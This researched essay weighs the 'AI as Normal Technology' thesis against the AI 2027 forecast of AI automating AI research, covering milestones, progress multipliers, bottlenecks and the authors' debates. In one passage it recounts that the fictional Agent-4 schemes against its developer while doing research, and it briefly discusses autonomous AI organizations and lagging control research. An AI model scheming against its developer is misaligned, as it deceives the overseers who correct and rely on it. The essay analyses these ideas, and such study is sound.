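# Does the "AI as normal technology" thesis underrate AI that automates AI research?

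## The two views and the terms of the dispute

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and that its effects will take decades to spread because people and institutions change slowly. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. That same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems and, by the end of 2027, outdo people at every cognitive task. The forecasters think Narayanan and Kapoor gave this possibility too little attention.

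Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but accept that it may transform society. They doubt that it will do so suddenly. They describe what they consider the median outcome without giving probabilities, and they warn readers that they are stating a worldview and have not tried to answer every counterargument.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, describes one path AI could take in detail, down to how many copies of an AI system are running in a given month. Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean based it on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result as a story. At publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost everything people can), though their median estimates were somewhat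 later.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's impact will be slow depends on distinguishing stages that people often conflate. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require firms to reorganize and legislatures to change the law.

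The main historical example in "AI as Normal Technology" is electrification, as the economic historian Paul David analysed it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

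"AI as Normal Technology" describes similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A method that does well in testing may also still make a poor product. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

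Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, rather than while companies develop it. If so, faster invention does not by itself bring faster change. Even if a laboratory found new methods twice as fast, hospitals and courts would still need time to adopt them.

AI companies are hard to place in this scheme. Their researchers build AI, which is invention, but when they start using it to write code or run experiments, they are also adopting it.

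### What AI research consists of

AI research at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic follows a cycle. Researchers come up with an idea, such as a change to the training method or a new kind of data, and write the code to test it. They run the experiment on the company's chips and evaluate the result. Then they decide what to try next and what should go into the company's next large model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario, divide this work into experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring experiments) and experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results). They sketch a typical month in which most of the computing power ("compute") goes to one big training run and several teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas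 that work at a small scale get larger tests, and the best go into the big run.

Coding is the part of AI research that AI can take over most easily, because AI has a great deal of existing code to learn from and a computer can often check whether new code works. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model, Claude, was already writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase.

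Choosing a research direction is harder to automate. It requires what the forecasters call "research taste," which means knowing which questions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from them. Feedback arrives late, and no simple test shows whether a piece of research mattered. Evaluation falls between the two, since a program can score a model on an exam, but deciding whether the exam measured anything worth knowing takes judgment. In general, a task is well-specified if a clear rule can check whether it succeeded, and open-ended if its goal and quality are matters of judgment.

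Computing power is a physical stock, not a task. AI can help researchers get more out of their existing chips and design better ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because they expect better chips to take substantial time to manufacture at scale.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) points out that companies train models specifically on problems with checkable answers, so progress in coding may not bring progress in the other abilities that research requires. Kokotajlo and Lifland take this difficulty seriously but expect companies to overcome it. They gave a 15% chance that the first AI to surpass the best human coders would already match the best researchers, or come very close. They gave a 55% chance that it would lack some skills that new training exercises could teach, and a 30% chance that closing the gap would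 require a scientific advance. These figures are judgments, and a reader who thinks research taste is a different kind of ability from coding would give the last case a good deal more weight.

The parts of a research project depend on one another, so speeding up one of them has a limited effect on the whole. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but estimate that research as a whole would go about five times faster, because teams would still wait for experiments and discuss results.

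Labour uplift differs from research acceleration. Labour uplift is how many times more work researchers and engineers get done with AI than without it. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI capability improves than it did in an earlier reference period. If a company's staff do twice as much work, its rate of progress will usually less than double, because its supply of chips has not doubled too.

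### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might improve themselves at a runaway pace goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio).

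Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises imply that the machine could design a better one, but they don't establish how much better it would be or how long the work would take. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the design might depend on experiments that thinking can't replace. Good also starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, whereas the present dispute is about weaker systems that do some of the research while people do the rest.

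Recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized, is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in capability that such a loop might cause, but RSI can happen without one. In the AI Futures Project's later model of the process, *AI Futures Model* (2025), a fast rise usually requires each doubling of capability to take less time than the one before. If each doubling takes longer instead, the loop still exists but progress fades. This happens in some of the project's own simulations until more computing power arrives.

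Companies sometimes use RSI in a stricter sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says that RSI in this sense has not arrived and is not inevitable. Because definitions differ, two people may agree on all the facts but disagree about whether self-improvement has begun.

### How the loop runs in *AI 2027*

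The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains its models to be good at AI research. The forecasters track the speedup with a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks OpenBrain would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI.

| Date in the scenario | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps researchers, mainly with code | 1.5 |
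| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at research engineering, but has the taste of a below-average company scientist | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 surpasses the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 run most of the research, and most staff can no longer usefully contribute | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

In the version of the story where OpenBrain keeps racing its competitors, an AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task follows in December 2027.

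*AI 2027* accounts for bottlenecks. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person, but algorithmic progress speeds up only about fiftyfold because the copies have to wait for experiments. This multiplier applies only to algorithms, which *AI 2027* treats as about half of normal AI progress. The rest comes from additional computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so the tenfold multiplier in June means that AI as a whole advances about five times faster. A high multiplier can also last only until the available improvements run out. If human researchers would have exhausted them in five to ten years, a company working 100 times faster would do so within weeks.

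The forecast's steep rise comes mostly from its multipliers for how much AI speeds up research, and doesn't depend on the remaining problems being easy. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that human researchers working without AI, and with no extra computing power, would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and another 19 years to get to an AI vastly better than the best human researcher. The forecast shortens each step to about four months because AI does more and more of the work. These estimates are very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years for the second step.

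The forecasters' original "superhuman coder" milestone required an AI 30 times faster than the company's best coder, with 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. They now mostly use the Automated Coder (AC), which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The engineers may still be useful to the company at that point, but less so than the AI.

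The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the corresponding milestone for research as a whole. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The 2025 scenario also required the SAR to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous, but AI Futures Project dropped that requirement in December 2025. The scenario's SAR date therefore refers to a somewhat different achievement from the SAR date in a 2026 forecast.

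### Four questions

To ask whether Narayanan and Kapoor underrate automated AI research is to ask several things, and the answers can come apart.

Whether "AI as Normal Technology" neglects the feedback loop of AI automating AI research depends partly on how one reads it. The paper discusses self-improvement only briefly, but this is a fault only if a longer discussion could have changed its conclusion.

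AI already does some of the work of AI research, since it writes code for the companies that build AI. It is still unclear whether AI will also choose the experiments and interpret them, and whether companies will let it.

A large labour uplift might produce only a modest research acceleration. Even a large acceleration could fade if computing power runs short or new ideas become harder to find.

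In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint article in Asterisk, the two camps narrowed their disagreement over whether a strong loop would undermine the thesis. They use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and cheaper, and they agree that if companies developed and deployed it within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether automated research would lead to that outcome. The forecasters expect that it would. Narayanan and Kapoor expect external bottlenecks to get in the way, meaning limits outside a system's technical design, such as a shortage of real-world data, regulation or the pace at which organizations change. They think strong AGI would have to learn from real-world use, so it could not be developed in a laboratory alone.

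The two views also conflict more directly over where the danger lies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, but Chinese spies steal it. Agent-4 later schemes against OpenBrain while working on the company's research. Neither harm depends on hospitals, courts or factories adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that using an AI system inside a company is already a form of deployment, but slow diffusion would then protect society only if diffusion is also slow inside AI companies.

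## What the essay says about AI improving AI

Nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 about AI speeding up AI research is in one section of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "Speed limits to progress in AI methods". That section is about 720 words long, roughly 5% of the essay. Recursive self-improvement gets one paragraph of 67 words. Elsewhere it comes up only in the caption to a chart of intelligence levels that they reproduce to criticize. In the introduction they also reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in a short time, and they give this as their reason for not looking further ahead.

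"AI as Normal Technology" covers this topic briefly because its case for slow impact rests on innovation and diffusion. According to the essay, that case would hold even if researchers could speed up progress in AI methods without limit. The speed limits described next in the essay supplement this argument.

"AI as Normal Technology" asserts this claim here without arguing for it, relying on its earlier discussion of electrification and the slow spread of AI through hospitals and other risky settings. Those cases show that people take a long time to adopt a technology that improves at an ordinary pace. They are weaker evidence about a technology that improves itself, because electric motors did not design better motors while factory owners were working out where to put them.

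Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and they call sudden improvements in AI methods "certainly possible".

### Crowded fields and stuck ideas

The first speed limit concerns ideas. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress keeps pace. They suggest that one way to measure progress is by how often new central ideas replace old ones, and they think AI has a poor record by that measure. Researchers have focused on popular approaches and neglected others, including neural networks, which they sidelined for decades. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has dominated for most of the last decade even though its limitations are well known.

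The essay's main evidence comes from *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), which proposes two reasons why more papers might bring less change. First, readers with too much to read judge new papers by how they relate to well-known ones, so researchers tie their work to famous papers and avoid ideas that don't fit. Second, new ideas interfere with one another when too many arrive at once. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. If sand falls one grain at a time, a single grain can sometimes set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if it falls quickly, many small slides disrupt one another and none spreads far.

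To test this, they analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers that cited it tended not to cite the work it built on. The table gives the values their statistical fits predict for small and large fields.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
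|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Share of new papers among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time for a successful paper to enter the top 0.1% by citations | 9 years | under 1 year |

Chu and Evans don't see the last row as good news for new ideas. In a small field, a paper can gain readers gradually as people find it in other papers' references, but in a very large field, the few papers that become famous do so almost at once.

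Large fields also tend to be old, and age alone might make a field's canon more stable. Chu and Evans try to separate the two effects in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. After accounting for subject and year, they find that a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of a field's ageing. The figures in the table imply a rise of nearly 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so much of the raw pattern probably comes from something other than size. They also find that individual authors cite the most famous papers more often as their field grows, so newcomers alone don't explain the change, but they say they can't rule out other causes.

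AI is one of the ten largest subjects in the study. But the study measures whether a field replaces its most-cited work, and a field can improve quickly without doing that. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe technical advances in AI as rapid, and the recent ones came while the transformer dominated, so the field progressed quickly with little turnover in its main ideas. A wider search for ideas might have brought even faster progress, but citation counts can't show whether it would have.

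The neural network example is also less clear than it seems. A few sentences later, Narayanan and Kapoor say that inadequate hardware partly held the technology back. If so, some of the researchers who ignored neural networks were responding sensibly to the hardware they had.

### Whether the finding applies inside AI companies

Chu and Evans describe a system in which ideas spread by winning over reviewers and readers. In an AI company, a team can test an idea before it is widely known by trying it in a small training run, comparing the resulting model with the old one and keeping the change if it helps.

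A blog post about *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (PNAS, 2021) calls the study's hypothesis "very plausible" but makes an exception for breakthroughs that a single researcher or small laboratory can check. The post's examples are the gene-editing tool CRISPR and deep learning, the modern form of neural networks. Deep learning supports both sides, because the field neglected it for decades but adopted it quickly once the results were plain.

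This exception probably covers a large share of the work in AI companies, since many of their improvements are changes to data, code or training whose effects can be tested within days or weeks. It covers radical ideas less well. A new kind of network might need years of refinement, or different chips, before it could match the transformer, and until then it would perform worse in tests than a design that thousands of people have tuned. Companies also hire from the same pool of researchers and watch one another closely, so they could keep herding around the same ideas even if they measured everything carefully.

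The problem of overloaded readers applies less clearly to AI researchers. It arises because a person can read only so many papers, and AI researchers might not share that limit. But if people still had to approve every major decision, AI systems could produce far more results than those people could judge, and the company would face the same shortage of attention. We can't tell from a study of human scientists which will happen.

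### When output grows faster than progress

Three months after the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to science as a whole in *Could AI slow science?* They describe a "production-progress paradox" in which scientists published 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, while progress, by the available measures, held steady or slowed. AI clearly raises individual scientists' output, but they think it might reduce collective progress.

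The essay cites a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, in which scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the older ones about as important as the newer ones. It also cites Matt Clancy's finding that about 90% of the discoveries behind the 1970 Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. Bloom and colleagues, whom it cites as well, found that research output per researcher has fallen in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine.

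One common explanation is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is at best part of the answer, because better tools keep opening new fields. They put more weight on the overload that Chu and Evans describe and on universities that reward scientists for publishing many papers. If these are the causes, AI that helps people write papers faster will make things worse. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

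Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the measures are rough. One citation-based measure doesn't rate AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. They also concede that the evidence is much clearer for progress relative to money and people than for total progress. This distinction matters a great deal for AI research, because total progress can still speed up if output per researcher falls but the number of researchers rises fast enough, and automation might supply a very large number of AI researchers. Economists' formal models of diminishing returns deal with this trade-off, but neither essay works through it.

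In their one remark about the AI research literature, Narayanan and Kapoor write that some AI researchers now co-author close to 100 papers a year, while the perceived pace of progress "seems mostly flat". They give no measurement of that pace, so the claim is an impression.

Much of their explanation also applies poorly to companies, by their own account. They say science behaves in surprising ways because it is not a market. Scientific errors can persist for years because few people gain from correcting them, whereas a software company finds its bugs through tests or complaints and loses customers if it doesn't fix them. Their worry that AI will solve problems without adding to human understanding also applies less to companies. A company that wants a better model may accept an improvement that nobody can explain, although its safety researchers might object.

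A later version of the argument fits companies better because it doesn't depend on journals or peer review. Commenting on a September 2026 chart of how much of its research Anthropic has automated, Narayanan pointed out that people who use the same or similar AI models will tend to arrive at similar ideas. He added that productivity gains are obvious immediately, while true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so organizations end up pursuing the wrong thing. He suspects it is too early to tell whether companies that rely on AI-led research will suffer from this.

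There is some sign of such narrowing in science. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study by Evans and co-authors, which found that scientists who use AI publish more papers and win promotion sooner, but that AI-assisted research concentrates on a smaller set of questions. These are associations, and the scientists who chose to use AI may already have differed from the rest.

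A reader who commented on *Could AI slow science?* on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the more basic objection that the essay discusses AI that is much like the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it responds to are predicting something very different. The same objection applies to using the paradox against recursive self-improvement, because a system that could judge which papers mattered might relieve the congestion that tools for writing papers may worsen.

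### Hardware, cost and four sentences on self-improvement

The April 2025 essay also briefly discusses physical and commercial limits. A shortage of suitable chips once held neural networks back, and computing costs still restrict newer methods, such as letting a model work for longer before it answers. Companies have also become less willing to share their findings. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how much these limits slow progress. Secrecy could slow the field as a whole without slowing the leading company, which would still have its own results and anything its rivals published.

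"AI as Normal Technology" then considers whether AI that does AI research could ease these limits. It says this remains to be seen, and that recursive self-improvement may be possible and may produce "unbounded speedups in methods". But it notes that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and it calls a continued gradual increase in automation more likely than a single, discontinuous moment when self-improvement arrives. The only source cited in the notes for the paragraphs on hardware and self-improvement is Timothy B. Lee's 2024 newsletter essay *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*.

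The premise is true. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) also reports that developers have used AI in AI design for years and that people remain in the loop. The prediction of a gradual increase has also held up reasonably well. Anthropic's staff, by the company's account, wrote code by hand until 2023, then moved gradually to copying short snippets from chatbots and, from 2025, to using agents that could write and edit whole files.

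But a process can be "gradual", passing through every intermediate stage, and still finish in two years. In *AI 2027*, self-improvement has no single starting moment, and the progress multiplier climbs in steps over about 20 months. The forecasters could therefore accept the essay's comparison almost word for word. To disagree with them, Narayanan and Kapoor would need to say how much each increase in automation speeds up the next one, and they don't do so in this passage.

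### "Nowhere close"

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) says that the original essay explains why the AI community is "nowhere close to RSI". The essay contains neither that phrase nor any estimate of how far away RSI is. The best candidates for such an explanation are the argument about herding and the last four paragraphs of the passage on speed limits, which discuss benchmarks and the history of AI.

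The essay compares AI research to climbing a mountain with false summits. Researchers set a test that seems to measure intelligence, build a system that passes it and then discover what the test left out. For decades, the field's guiding goal was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Language models can now arguably pass it, but they can't do many of the things people expected of a machine that could. In 1956, the organizers of the Dartmouth conference hoped to make significant progress toward general AI with ten people in two months.

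This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know how far away general AI is. It supports "further than it looks" better than it supports "nowhere close", because people who can't judge the distance can't be sure that it is large. The history also concerns general AI, and recursive self-improvement might require less. A system that could do machine-learning research but couldn't practise law or run a farm might still build a better successor.

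Narayanan and Kapoor make a more specific argument about sample-efficient learning, the ability to learn from few examples. People often name it as one of the last missing pieces of general AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it may not be a single piece, since there may be no one algorithm that provides it in every setting. Language models can already learn a task from a few examples in their instructions, but only for a limited set of tasks. If AI research required this ability in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, automating the research would be a long way off, though the essay doesn't make that connection. An AI system doing this research can also generate a lot of its own data by running experiments, so its need to learn from few examples is less obvious than that of a doctor facing a rare disease.

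Herding comes closest to supporting the claim. If self-improvement requires a new paradigm, and AI researchers are unusually bad at finding new paradigms, the wait could be long. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the community "might be particularly bad" at finding them compared with other sciences. The other premise, that today's methods can't produce self-improvement, needs a separate defence. The guide adds that its authors have since become aware of many more unsolved research problems, but it doesn't list them.

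If recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires full autonomy, the claim that AI was "nowhere close" to it was easy to defend in 2025. In the looser sense of RSI, the authors almost say it has begun when they remark that AI development already relies heavily on AI.

The phrase has aged badly in both senses, especially the second. Salvaggio reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models recently made as much progress in one year as they would have made in about two at the earlier pace, mostly because of AI assistance. Narayanan's emphasis has also shifted. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example that people should take seriously.

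### AI companies as users of their own AI

The April 2025 essay never discusses AI companies adopting their own systems, although its definition of adoption covers this. Several of the obstacles to adoption it describes are weaker when the developer and the user are the same company. For instance, an organization may hesitate to share private data with an AI developer, but an AI company can train a model on its own research records without sharing them with another company.

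Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that feedback loops run slowly where errors do serious harm and simulation is difficult, a test that one could apply to these companies. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but needed more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people.

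AI research falls somewhere between the two. A failed experiment wastes chips and time but rarely harms anyone outside the company, and a computer can score many of the results. But the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat often, and nobody can simulate whether a research direction will matter in five years. "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't place AI research on this scale, although doing so would help settle the dispute over self-improvement more than anything in its passage on speed limits.

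Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to discussing AI that automates AI research in their section on policy. They warn against "AI organizations", complex systems of many AI agents that a developer controls and runs alongside ordinary organizations, because they fear such systems would gain too much autonomy and access to resources. A laboratory with thousands of AI agents doing research would fit that description closely, but they bring up the idea as a misguided safety measure and don't consider that a company might build one to do its own research.

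## The forecasters' charge and the authors' reply

Scott Alexander and his fellow forecasters answered Narayanan and Kapoor later in 2025. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they dispute six claims, among them that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. They expect AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and to come out of it so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. They call this the key disagreement between the two camps, and think it underlies the other six, but say it is "something of a sideshow" in the original essay.

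The forecasters' complaint about proportion is accurate, but their account of what Narayanan and Kapoor said about AI research is less so. They write that the two admit AI research is going very fast by all metrics and object only that it might one day become conformist. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted only that papers are multiplying, and they suspected that the field was already conformist. They also mentioned scarce hardware, in a passage that the forecasters cut from their quotation. The forecasters don't trust paper counts either. They prefer the research group Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress, which they read as showing that the field is advancing very quickly.

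The forecasters' objection to the word "gradual" is stronger. Their own model has no discontinuities either, but they point out that a smooth curve can still rise very fast. Mount Everest is steep, even though any point on it is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. Suppose AI capability took twelve months to double, then six, then three, and so on, halving each time. It would never jump, but ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take just under two years.

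Smoothness still matters to Narayanan because he expects it to give people warning. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked him about this in a published conversation from April 2025, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He answered that progress is continuous by default, that researchers can help keep it so, and that without continuity policymakers would be in a very bad place, like people told to prepare for aliens who might land tomorrow. The last point is a reason to hope for continuity, but it isn't evidence that progress will be continuous. Even smooth progress gives useful warning only if somebody is measuring the right thing and institutions can react in time.

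### The argument in steps

The forecasters' case against the normal-technology thesis has four steps:

1. Within years, AI automates AI research.
2. AI capability then rises far above today's level.
3. AI that capable overcomes the external limits on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely.
4. Their prediction of slow, manageable change therefore fails.

Kokotajlo gave his own version in a debate with Narayanan on the podcast episode Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), in which AI progresses from automated coding to automated research to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI that is at least slightly better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task. Both he and Lifland regard this progression as more than a loose illustration. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agreed with his interviewer that readers should take the shape of the acceleration seriously, even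 though many of the scenario's concrete details are unlikely.

Narayanan told Kokotajlo that the world in 2027 would look more or less like the world in 2025, and Kokotajlo agreed. In Kokotajlo's scenario, capabilities advance rapidly inside AI companies during 2027 while the economy barely changes, and the transformation comes in 2028. A calm economy before then is therefore poor evidence for either side, so it is more important to know what is happening inside the companies.

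Near the middle of the debate, Kokotajlo summarized Narayanan as not expecting superintelligence soon and, separately, not thinking it would transform the economy that fast if it came. Narayanan accepted the summary. Either objection would defeat Kokotajlo's argument, but the two need different evidence.

### Whether AI can automate the research

The forecasters expect AI to automate AI research within years, based on their own timelines forecast, with some support from the companies' stated plans. Narayanan and Kapoor originally thought this was a long way off. In the debate with Kokotajlo, Narayanan argued that most tasks resemble writing more than chess. Human chess players are limited by computation, so a computer can far outperform them. Writers are limited by knowledge of the world, by disagreement over what good writing is and by how persuasive any text can be, so thinking faster helps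 them little. But he made an exception, which counts against his and Kapoor's original view, for "AI research itself, which is a purely computational problem".

If that is right, AI research is one of the few fields in which AI could far outperform people, and the forecasters' argument depends on that field. Kokotajlo did not challenge the remark.

By his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan was describing AI research differently. He said a company that announced recursive self-improvement might mean one of two very different things. It might have a language model that suggests many small changes to a system's design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the established practice of having a computer try different settings for a model. Or the company might have replaced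 the creativity of everyone whose ideas go into improving AI, including hundreds of thousands of researchers elsewhere.

He predicts that near-term self-improvement could greatly increase AI's speed and efficiency, because a computer can measure both. He does not expect the same for creativity, which he considers the clearest case of something no test can verify. His explanation, drawn from cognitive science, is that people improve their mental representation of a problem while they work on it, so someone who sleeps on it may return better equipped. He argues that today's AI systems can't do this, and that research on continual learning mostly aims to stop them from forgetting things. He calls these ideas hypotheses and says they need testing.

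Speed and efficiency matter in the forecasters' account, though. If a company halves the computing power that each automated researcher needs, it can run twice as many on the same chips, and they can look for further efficiency gains. This loop could start without much creativity. Narayanan's argument is more relevant to how far the loop would get before it ran out of improvements that a computer can check.

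### From automated research to superhuman AI

In the debate, Kokotajlo estimated that AI slightly better than the best human researchers would make AI research go about 25 times faster. As one method, his team asked researchers at AI companies how much their work would slow down with less computing power. If the AIs doing the research think 30 times faster than people but use the same chips, they have a thirtieth of the usual computing power for each hour of thinking. They are like a human company with a thirtieth of its chips, running 30 times faster. If having so few chips would slow the human company to a third of its normal pace, for example, the net gain would be tenfold. The team combined this with a second method, in which they looked for savings at each stage of research, and then lowered the result to be conservative.

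Kokotajlo rightly called the calculation hasty. The survey answers are guesses about a company that nobody has run, but the method does account for the shortage of chips.

Narayanan objected that if AI ends up only a little better than people at most tasks, it is hard to see where a dramatic acceleration would come from. Kokotajlo answered that much of it would come from the AIs' number and speed. He asked listeners to imagine a million aliens landing, each slightly better than the best human at everything, and their population doubling every six months. Within a few years, he argued, they would rival humanity. Narayanan replied that people don't have to treat AI as an alien colony, with control over resources and no supervision. That may be so, but it concerns what people would let such systems do and doesn't show that companies couldn't build them.

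The two camps also disagree about how much room there is above human performance. Kokotajlo argued that in fields where a few people vastly outperform ordinary professionals, it would be a strange coincidence if the absolute limit lay just above the best person so far. He thinks research is such a field, but plumbing may not be. Narayanan replied that one very fast surgeon doesn't make a hospital very fast, because the rest of the hospital limits its speed. Whether this comparison holds for AI research depends on how much of the process AI can take over. It holds if AI can do only the equivalent of the surgeon's part.

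Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a ceiling because AI must learn many things from the world, through trials and experiments that take time and can hurt people. AI Futures Project replies that this is a claim about how many examples an AI needs. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The forecasters see no reason to assume that AI will never learn as efficiently as people, or more efficiently.

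This answers only part of the objection. A commenter on the post pointed out that people learning to ride bicycles and motorcycles pick up movements that nobody teaches them and they can't explain, perhaps because evolution already supplied the necessary circuits. If so, the hours spent in lessons understate how much a person needed to learn. Some experiments are also slow regardless of the learner. A trial of whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes five years, however few patients the analyst needs.

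Narayanan told Cotra that it would count against his speed limit if AI trained on games carried its skills over to open-ended tasks, or if developers built truly convincing simulations. He would be most persuaded by a real-world skill developed mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. Cotra worries that companies are aiming for exactly this by using simulations and work inside the company to develop a general system that learns new tasks from few examples. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment.

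### Whether capability removes external limits

If a company did build such a system, the forecasters say, the most aggressive adopters would set the pace of change, not the most careful ones. Their argument depends mainly on AI companies, governments and the military, and they think adoption delays matter least inside the companies. They add that a company with superintelligence could use it on the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay, which is a serious omission if governments move fast because they fear a rival.

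Kokotajlo estimated that it would take about a year to go from superintelligence to a fully automated economy. He started from the speed at which American factories switched to making aircraft in the Second World War, and assumed that superintelligent managers would be three to five times faster, since SpaceX seems to work about five times faster than Boeing. These are loose analogies, and he admitted he was very uncertain. The estimate also depends on governments removing obstacles as they did in wartime. He expects American leaders to do so for fear of losing to China, and he described this as a prediction about politics, not technology.

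Narayanan gave two kinds of answer. One is that removing a bottleneck usually exposes another. The internet let people look up facts instantly, but it didn't make knowledge work ten times more productive, as people once expected, because looking things up is only one step among many. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the blogger technologik similarly separates faster improvement in models from faster change in society, and doubts that better capabilities will remove the barriers between the two as easily as people assume.

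Narayanan also answers that institutions can refuse to hand over power to AI. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, the airline had to compensate the customer, and he expects such liability to make firms careful. He said that if governments did put AI in charge of factories and give it legal authority, the public would already have lost, whether or not a catastrophe followed.

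Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a terrible position. He thinks events are heading there, and that anyone who waits to object until companies have superintelligence will lose the political fight. Narayanan's forecast here is partly a recommendation, as he and Kapoor say themselves, and people may not follow a recommendation even if it is right. When Kokotajlo asked what would happen if very powerful AI did come by the end of 2027, Narayanan said that he would have been massively wrong about timing, and that if capability sped up greatly but research on controlling AI did not, "we're in a bad place".

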